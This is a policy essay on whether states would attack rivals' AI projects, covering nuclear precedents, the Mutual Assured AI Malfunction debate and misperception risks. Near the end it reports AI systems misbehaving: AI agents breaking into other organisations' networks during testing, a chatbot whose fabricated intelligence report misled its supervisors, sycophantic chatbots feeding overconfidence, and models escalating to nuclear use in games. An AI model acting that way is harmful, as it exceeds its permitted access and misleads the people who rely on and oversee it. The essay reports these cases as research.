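*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two states had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. They conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they think a particular rival's bomb would be a serious threat.

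When other researchers re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps' analysis with the original data and code, they got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. That confirms the calculation, but it rests on few cases. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts somewhat more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Some, such as the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The study also covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation may not apply to an attack on a nuclear power.

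The four cases differ on several points that could explain why some governments attacked and others did not:

| | Soviet Union, 1945–49 | China, 1963–64 | Iraq, 1981 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected threat | Very large | Disputed in Washington | Survival, in Israel's view | Survival, in Israel's view |
| Certainty | A bomb was likely, but its date was unknown | A bomb was likely, but its date was unknown | Iraq's intentions and the reactor's output were disputed | Iran had the means, but its intentions were disputed |
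| Ability to find and destroy the programme | Poor | Partial, with one plant misidentified | Good, with one reactor in the open | Partial, with some sites deep underground |
| Power to retaliate | Could overrun western Europe | Could attack Taiwan and US bases | Weak | Missiles, but weakened allies and air defences |
| Alternatives to force | International control, containment | Deterrence, trade controls | Inspections, limits on fuel | Talks already under way |
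| Outcome | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |

The attackers had weaker opponents, which suggests that the risk of retaliation matters more than Fuhrmann and Kreps found. The size of the threat does not explain the attacks, since a Soviet bomb was more dangerous to the United States than an Iraqi one would have been. Certainty does not explain them either, because it was lacking in all four cases. Alternatives to force also existed each time, although Israel had little faith in them. But four cases cannot settle this, especially since Israel carried out both attacks. A small country may judge that it could not survive even a few nuclear explosions, whereas the United States was large and well armed enough to rely on deterrence.

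### Is AI like a nuclear programme?

The most advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, depends on large industrial sites and on materials from a few suppliers. After 1964 the United States used trade controls to keep advanced technology out of China's nuclear programme, much as it now restricts exports of AI chips. Analysts could misjudge the work inside a data centre as badly as they misjudged Baotou. An attack could persuade the victim to rebuild in secret and try harder, as Iraq did.

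It would be harder to tell when a rival was close to superintelligence than when it was close to a nuclear bomb. In August 1964 a satellite photographed a tower at China's test site, and the explosion two months later proved that China had the bomb. Superintelligence might arrive without any visible test, and governments might disagree about whether a particular system qualified.

Destroying an AI model would also be harder than destroying Iraq's reactor, because a company can copy the model to another data centre before the first one is bombed. If the leader in AI had enough chips, it could also run many copies without the years of production that the United States needed to build its first fifty bombs.

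Delaying a rival might be more useful than it was in the nuclear cases. The United States already had nuclear weapons in 1964, so an attack on China's nuclear program would only have postponed the day when China had them too. In a race for superintelligence, the attacker might still be trying to build it. If the attacker was a year behind, an attack that delayed its rival by eighteen months would put the attacker six months ahead.

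Robert Johnson's main reassurance might also not apply to superintelligence. He thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb because it would remain far stronger than China. A government that expected superintelligence to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage could not expect to remain stronger.

However, the risk of nuclear retaliation, the strongest reason for restraint, is greater now than in any of the four cases, because the United States and China both already have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, China, Iraq and Iran had none when their rivals were deciding whether to attack them.

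## Would a state that is falling behind attack its rival's AI projects?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash argue in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, that a state that is falling behind would probably not attack its rival's AI projects. They examined three scenarios in which a state might use force over AGI, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they thought a state that already had AGI was more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI was to attack to stop a rival from developing it. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but words the second as a claim about preventive attacks, which need not become wars.

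The leader might plausibly be more dangerous than the state falling behind. A state with AGI knows that the technology works, while a state watching a rival's progress has to guess. The leader might also be able to use its AI to plan an attack and defend itself afterwards. And a leader whose rival is catching up is itself about to decline, as in the earlier example of a temporary advantage. So if the United States reached AGI first, an American attack on Chinese laboratories might be a greater danger than a Chinese attack on American ones.

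### What raises the pressure to attack

In a summary of the final version, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four things that Burdette and Demelash think matter most:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

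The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to risk war now.

The fourth item matters because a state might be able to defeat its rival and still prefer not to. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even if the United States were certain to win a confrontation with China, it might lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and risk a few surviving warheads hitting its cities. A Chinese government that believed this would have less reason to fear an American lead, but only if it trusted Washington to weigh these losses and risks the same way.

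The four items can go into one calculation. As in the nuclear example, suppose a government counts being overthrown as a loss of 1,000 and a nuclear war as a loss of 2,000. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival's AI will give the rival a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the rival would then overthrow it. An attack would remove 60 per cent of that danger. The attack is therefore worth

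0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 150,

and the government should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 150 / (150 + 2,000), or about 7 per cent. If it became 90 per cent sure of each of the first two points, the attack would be worth 486 and the acceptable risk would rise to about 20 per cent. The weapons and the data centres are the same in both cases. Only the government's beliefs have changed.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people who advise governments face a dilemma. It seems irresponsible not to warn leaders about what powerful AI might do, but leaders who believe the warnings are more likely to attack. Any attempt to keep the peace by threatening AI projects has the same problem, because nobody would make such a threat, or take it seriously, without believing that AI could change the balance of power.

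### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

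The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that rivals would have a reason to intervene in a state's AI project whether or not it went well. The state might dominate them if the project succeeded, and an AI that escaped the state's control might endanger them as well as the state.

The threatened response escalates in steps. A government would start with espionage to find out what its rival was doing. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and the last is wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether they are enough before it tries more dangerous ones.

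Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers already face such threats, but they do not think the situation is stable by default. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out most of the measures meant to stabilise it. Governments would explain the escalation ladder in advance and regularly discuss which projects they would treat as a threat. They would avoid fortifying their own data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for AI dominance, and would eventually let others verify what their chips were doing. The original proposal also calls for building data centres away from cities.

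This means that each government has to leave its most valuable laboratories open to attack. Delaney concludes that someone who favours MAIM should advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside. But a laboratory that Chinese or American spies can enter may also be open to criminals and terrorists, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI away from them.

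Critics say the proposal mixes a forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects unprompted with a recommendation that they should. Either could be right without the other, and the forecast matters more for judging the risk of war.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to strike first. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the two situations have little in common. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to work. None of this is clearly true of a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant the comparison to be exact. They say MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who did the damage. They think the attacks on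 Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. That precedent is not very encouraging, since the strikes of 2025 did not settle the dispute over the programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to reply.

### Where is the line?

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one trigger in particular, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They reason that this is the most likely route to a sudden and overwhelming lead.

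Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Something close to that is happening now, because AI agents do much of this work. If people did 30 per cent of the work one year, 20 per cent the next and 10 per cent the year after, it would be unclear in which year a rival should strike.

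David Abecassis adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, that the line is also in a dangerous place. Once a company has AIs that can do all its research, it may be very close to superintelligence, and an ordinary business use could turn into a bid for dominance within days or weeks. The skills involved are also hard to isolate. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that, and developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be.

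Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. The speed matters because a rival that needed two months to confirm what was happening and another month to decide and act would have time to spare if the transition took a year, but would be too late if it took six weeks.

They also argue that a threat does not need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no one has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. It is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. And if talks failed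 to make the line clear, the other side would learn from the first mild act of sabotage that it had crossed one.

These are fair points, but governments have long defended their borders and power grids, and almost everyone agrees that blacking out a country is hostile. Training a better AI model, by contrast, is for now a normal business activity.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in very large data centres. Rivals could see these far more easily than a change in how a company does its research. But states would have to give up or delay much more of the useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing accepting that under threat.

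### What a rival can see

Even if states agreed on a line, they would have to detect when a rival crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign government could judge how dangerous a system was, even if it knew where the data centre was. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. It could instead threaten other targets until its rival allowed inspections, but that would be blackmail on an unprecedented scale.

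Espionage could fill part of the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and intelligence agencies need no special reason to spy on foreign technology. Delaney also expects China to follow American progress closely, but he thinks stealing the facts is easier than working out what they mean. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If these doubts are wrong, China's spies might report American progress accurately and its government might still see no reason to act.

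That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also mean that MAIM had failed, because the American project would go ahead without interference.

### Hidden computers and quick repairs

The largest AI projects are currently easy to find. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off enormous heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja think developers could not easily put these buildings underground. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to change, since a company might spread its work across many smaller sites or a government might build fortified ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that either move would take a lot of time and effort and slow the project down. Delaney similarly argues that if the United States moved its AI somewhere safer, the delay might give China time to catch up, which is much of what an attack would have achieved.

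Several RAND researchers want to make AI projects harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single site is vital. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a whole policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on how the superpowers made their rivalry more stable during the Cold War, and want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

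Supporters of MAIM recommend nearly the opposite, and each side has a point. In the calculation above, the convinced government would accept a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war for an attack that removed 60 per cent of the danger. If stronger data centres meant the attack removed only 10 per cent, it would be worth only 81, and the government should not accept a risk above about 4 per cent. But a rival that could no longer interfere would have no way to stop a bid for dominance short of a wider war.

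A government that saw its rival starting a five-year programme to protect its data centres would know that sabotage would become harder as the work progressed. The programme could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless it went slowly or both states did it together.

An attack also has to do lasting damage. Abecassis thinks that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it, since developers keep saved copies of their models and can restart from them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is the most famous successful sabotage, and it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, Abecassis often saw the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen sabotage, or even a military strike,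 halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and the players were guessing about the technology.

A threat only to wreck a state's AI project may give the state little reason to back down. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the state loses its programme whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked. Suppose a project costs 100 and success would be worth 1,000. If the worst that sabotage can do is destroy the project, going ahead is worthwhile unless the sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of working. If the rival is also certain to do 400 of damage to other targets, going ahead stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 50 per cent.

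So a threat to punish would deter much better than a threat to disrupt, but it would also be far more likely to lead to war. Abecassis thinks MAIM would end up relying on threats to punish, because delay alone looks like a weak deterrent when the prize is lasting dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They think the threats would still be useful because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. But that knowledge seems more likely to help the rivals decide to go to war than to help them avoid it.

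### One nuclear power attacks another

The United States and China would each have to consider how the other might respond to an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Texas would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear, so American commanders might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the warhead was nuclear.

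The 2018 review supports both sides of the debate. Hendrycks and Khoja take American warnings about cyberattacks as proof that vague threats can work. Wildeford and Delaney take them as a reason to expect that China would not dare to attack. If both are right, the American threat to retaliate for an attack on its data centres is more believable than the Chinese threat meant to stop the United States from racing, because China would have to start the fighting.

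Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and sabotage would be self-defence. They also say that the danger of a hasty attack comes from the race itself, with or without MAIM. This seems partly right, since a government that feared for its survival would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. But advertising sabotage as a normal policy tool could make it easier to choose, and who is in the right matters little if the victim thinks it is under attack. Michael Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience instead, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

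Ideas about legitimate targets can change quickly. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. This makes it harder to rule out attacks on commercial data centres. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain had nuclear weapons, and the war had already begun, so the bombing is weaker evidence that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

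Among the states that are behind, Russia might be more dangerous than China. China has good models and a large industry, so it can hope to follow closely or steal what it needs. Russia cannot compete in AI at all but has thousands of nuclear warheads. Delaney thinks Russia may therefore have more reason than China to sabotage a leader. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

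### How likely is it?

Delaney breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three steps and gives his own probability for each. He assumes that the United States is ahead.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

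Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence, in which threats or attacks hold back American AI and the two countries avoid a major war. The same numbers imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, a figure Delaney does not work out. In some of those cases the two countries would only go on sabotaging each other, but a great-power war would most likely come from one of them.

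These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect each other. If China expected the United States to fight back, it would be less likely to attack. The figures are compatible with the RAND finding that war is improbable, because Delaney's second step includes cyberattacks that might never lead to war.

The third step depends a good deal on American politics. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China, and Beijing might agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. But giving way to sabotage would look weak. Delaney suggests that a president might describe a slowdown as a response to safety worries at home, which would be easier to defend. Washington might also fail to take the threat seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

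Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only a possibility, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine a government fighting a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons may not last. American officials now use the term "Super Intelligence" every day, although a government that uses it for chatbots may have become less able to recognise actual superintelligence. Doubt about whether an attack would work could fade or grow, depending on how both countries build their data centres. Nuclear weapons are the obstacle least likely to disappear before superintelligence arrives.

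On the other side, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it risked nuclear war to get them out. They think a government might take a similar risk to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival's laboratories.

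Kennedy, however, had aerial photographs of the missiles and an option between protest and attack. He sent the navy to stop more weapons from reaching Cuba, which gave Khrushchev several days to think. A government worried about a rival's AI might have no evidence that would convince its own allies. Its closest equivalent to a naval blockade would be to cut off the rival's supply of chips.

### If China were about to win

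Most of this debate casts China as the attacker. In a CNAS report on how each country might gain or lose from AGI, Jacob Stokes also considers the reverse case, in which China makes a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robots, and comes close to AGI before the United States. He wants the US government to study in advance whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations or military strikes could stop China. He includes preventive strikes, made before China has AGI.

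He is asking for plans, not an attack. American agencies would need to decide what evidence would justify extreme measures, and weigh the risk that a strike on Chinese data centres would lead to a general war. He also suggests that the United States could copy or steal China's technology, and thinks China's own alleged theft would justify this. But for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to steal technological secrets.

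William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres because of what someone might do with them later. Stokes could reply that a president without a plan would make a worse decision under pressure. The Joint Chiefs drew up plans against China's nuclear programme in 1963, and the United States never used them.

If the United States could steal China's model within weeks, it would have much less reason to bomb the data centre that trained it, and the same applies to China. Theft narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything, and the victim may not notice. Perfect security would prevent such theft and might leave a frightened rival with only violent options. But each theft also puts a dangerous system in more hands.

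### How a war could start over Taiwan

The link that Rendall and colleagues see between an AI race and war over Taiwan could run in two directions.

An AI race could give China a new motive to act against Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware, most of which depends on Taiwan, for months or years. If China feared an American lead, it could disrupt that supply without attacking American territory. China would lose chips too, but American export controls already deny it many of the best ones.

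Whether a blockade of Taiwan would work depends on how quickly China expected superintelligence to arrive. Suppose all new American chips came from Taiwan and would double the country's computing power every year. Without deliveries, the United States would have about 30 per cent less computing power after six months than it would otherwise have had, and almost 90 per cent less after three years. A blockade would therefore be a response to a long race, and would do very little to stop an intelligence explosion already running on chips the United States owned.

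A worried Chinese government would also have a reason to act early, because a blockade of Taiwan would hurt American AI less each year as the United States and its allies build more chip plants of their own. But it might equally decide to wait, if it thought the United States would be less willing to fight for Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's factories.

A war that began for older reasons could also lead to attacks on AI projects. China might blockade or invade Taiwan, and the United States might intervene, though American policy deliberately leaves that uncertain. Delaney notes that once the two countries were fighting, attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish. The main obstacle to a preventive strike is that it would start a war between nuclear powers, and in this case the war would already have started. Both sides would also have an ordinary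 military reason to attack data centres, because by then their opponents would be using AI to fight.

This second route requires only a crisis over Taiwan at a time when one government believes its rival is a year or two from a decisive advantage. No one has to decide that superintelligence is worth a war. The government that feels threatened might otherwise accept a ceasefire and wait for a better opportunity, but if it expected to be helpless by then, it would have a strong reason to go on fighting.

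## Would uncertainty about AI make war by miscalculation more likely?

A government can believe that its rival is a year or two from a decisive advantage and be badly wrong. Americans made this kind of mistake about missiles, and John F. Kennedy warned in the 1960 presidential campaign of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was well ahead. Governments cannot use satellite photographs in the same way to settle how close a rival is to a decisive advantage in AI.

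### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' 2025 volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI progress is harder for a rival to measure than a stock of missiles and launchers, which can be counted. AI progress depends on data, private computing clusters and code, and a developer can copy code, hide it or reveal only part of it.

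Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks rivals can at least estimate each other's computing power. But it may be hard to judge how capable a country's AI is from that estimate. The country may run its AI in a data centre abroad, it can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a new model, and a better algorithm gets more out of each chip.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, fill only part of this gap. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't show which is better. Unlike decisions in war, test questions also tend to have clear answers and no opponent trying to mislead the model. A high score in programming reveals little about how a model would direct an air defence network while an enemy fed it false signals.

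The strongest models may also be secret. Suppose the best public American model is seven months ahead of the best public Chinese one, and each country has a secret model six months ahead of its best public one. If each government compares its own secret model with its rival's public one, Washington will think it is 13 months ahead, while Beijing will think it is only one month behind. A careful government would allow for its rival having a secret model, but it would have to guess how capable that model was.

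Even a perfect measurement of an AI model's capabilities would leave its military value uncertain. A state can test a missile's range over the ocean, often while its rival tracks the flight by radar, but it can't test a cyberattack on the rival's actual command network without starting the attack. The result would also depend on defences that the rival keeps hidden.

### When both sides expect to win

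Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each expects a war to cost it 10. War then seems to be worth

0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

to each of them. Together they demand at least 120, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both. At least one state must be wrong, because their true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. But neither has to be foolish. As in Fearon's theory, each may know something about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal.

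A deal becomes possible again if war would do more damage. The two estimates add up to 140 per cent, 40 points too many, so a deal exists whenever the combined damage to both states is more than 40. If each state would suffer damage of 30, fighting is worth only 40 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each of them between 40 and 60. A nuclear war would do far more damage, so this much overconfidence would not make either state choose one.

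It could still lead to a smaller clash, because a state may expect its rival to back down. Suppose each state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will give way, and that a clash would cost it 200 if neither does. Standing firm is then worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

Giving way is worth 0, so both stand firm and clash. If a clash meant a loss of 300, standing firm would be worth −20 and both would look for a way to avoid it. A loss of 200 could represent a one in five chance that the clash would become a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage the clash only if leaders think it is likely enough to escalate to nuclear war. A government that trusted its AI to win quickly, or to keep the fighting limited, might greatly underestimate that chance.

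### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described a security dilemma in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If the others cannot tell whether a new capability is meant for defence or attack, they assume the worst and arm themselves. Kreps thinks this kind of deep uncertainty explains the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962.

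She would therefore prefer AI to progress quickly, as long as rivals could watch it happen. Published test results and the size and energy use of computing clusters would help governments update their expectations. She thinks AGI, once it existed, could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies would run their own simulations, but could agree on common assumptions and formats so they could compare the results.

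Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed, and a race gives each side a reason to hide what it has. She acknowledges that a state that opens up may lose its advantage if its rival stays secretive. Clearer information also does not always calm a rivalry. In October 1961, the United States exposed Soviet weakness by announcing that it was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for that weakness.

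Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks companies racing to get there already cut corners. Outside testers once had many months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do so. Brundage expects armies to feel the same pressure, because a cautious army will worry about falling behind a reckless one.

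One result could be what he calls a flash war, in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for people to stop the fighting from escalating. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled some of the strangest trades, but governments could not cancel a missile strike. Brundage also thinks fast progress would feed the fear of a disarming strike.

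Brundage would be right if serious accidents became more common as companies released models faster, and if officials justified skipping checks by pointing to a rival's progress. Kreps would be right if crises mostly arose where governments knew least about each other's AI, and if their estimates of it converged as the technology matured. There isn't enough evidence yet to confirm either view. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' networks during testing, which fits Brundage's warning, but those accidents did not cause a crisis between great powers.

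Brundage has been closer on timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks far too long now that AI agents do much of the engineering behind new AI. The ambiguous period may therefore be short even if no one chooses to shorten it. But the leading companies hold back their strongest models, so progress is fast without the visibility Kreps wanted, a combination that is bad on both of their accounts.

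### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report, whose appearance did not show how weak the evidence was. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the report was in the standard format that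 commanders are used to trusting.

Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the public account relies on anonymous sources.

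CNN quoted the view that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, the two countries agreed to an inspection in port, where Saudi inspectors searched the ship with American advisers present and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. No chatbot was involved in that mistake, so false intelligence is not a new problem. But in 2026 the two countries could have been in an armed confrontation at sea before Beijing had a chance to explain what was on board.

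The case may not be unusual. One of CNN's sources said AI had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to publish faster. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, but the agencies still had no single standard for checking the tools' output. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes a Chinese scholar, Shen Yi, who blames putting speed before verification. Feng's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reason to criticise the Pentagon, but some of CNN's American sources made much the same complaint.

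This case supports Brundage more than Kreps, because haste rather than ignorance about AGI caused the error. The chatbot also did not have to escape anyone's control, unlike the AI in the superintelligence accidents that worry people most. The journalist Sam Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that it misled people who were directly supervising it.

### Less time to decide

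On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A faster system might have passed the warning on before anyone had questioned it.

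AI is already speeding up ordinary military decisions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter interviewed by GZERO Media (2026), says the American military's Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson thinks they are becoming less able to check the information behind it. A staff with 240 working hours a day to review targets could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000, but less than three on each of 5,000. Requiring a human to approve every strike is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to disagree.

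People may also trust the machine too much when they do have time. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research on this tendency, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In the experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. AI advice could therefore improve a government's decisions on average and still make its worst mistakes more likely.

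Defense One also reports on a Princeton study of chatbots that agree too readily with their users. The 557 participants had to find the rule behind a series of numbers. Those who talked to an ordinary chatbot became more confident but seldom found the rule. Those who received unbiased examples found it about five times as often. A leader who suspected an attack might become overconfident in the same way if a chatbot looked for evidence to support the suspicion.

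Experience with AI affects how much people trust it. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Giving AI tools to millions of staff could leave many of them knowing just enough to rely on AI too much, at least for a while.

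The AI's own judgment in a crisis may also be poor. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, designed for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. One model that was cautious in open-ended games became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Games with no lives at stake are weak evidence about real advice, and newer models may behave differently. The other three experiments did not test trained officers in a real emergency either. Training might make officers more sceptical than ordinary participants, but fear and lack of sleep could have the opposite effect.

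### What practitioners believe

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In the foreword, the institute's head, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan warn that officials may rely on AI too much in one area while underestimating it in another. For example, officials might treat AI as a war-winning weapon in cyber operations but fail to see how it could affect intelligence work.

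Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. They would not prioritize building general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they leaned towards caution over speed. They considered slow response the biggest weakness in defending against AI threats. They agreed that the government could not independently test AI systems, but disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered.

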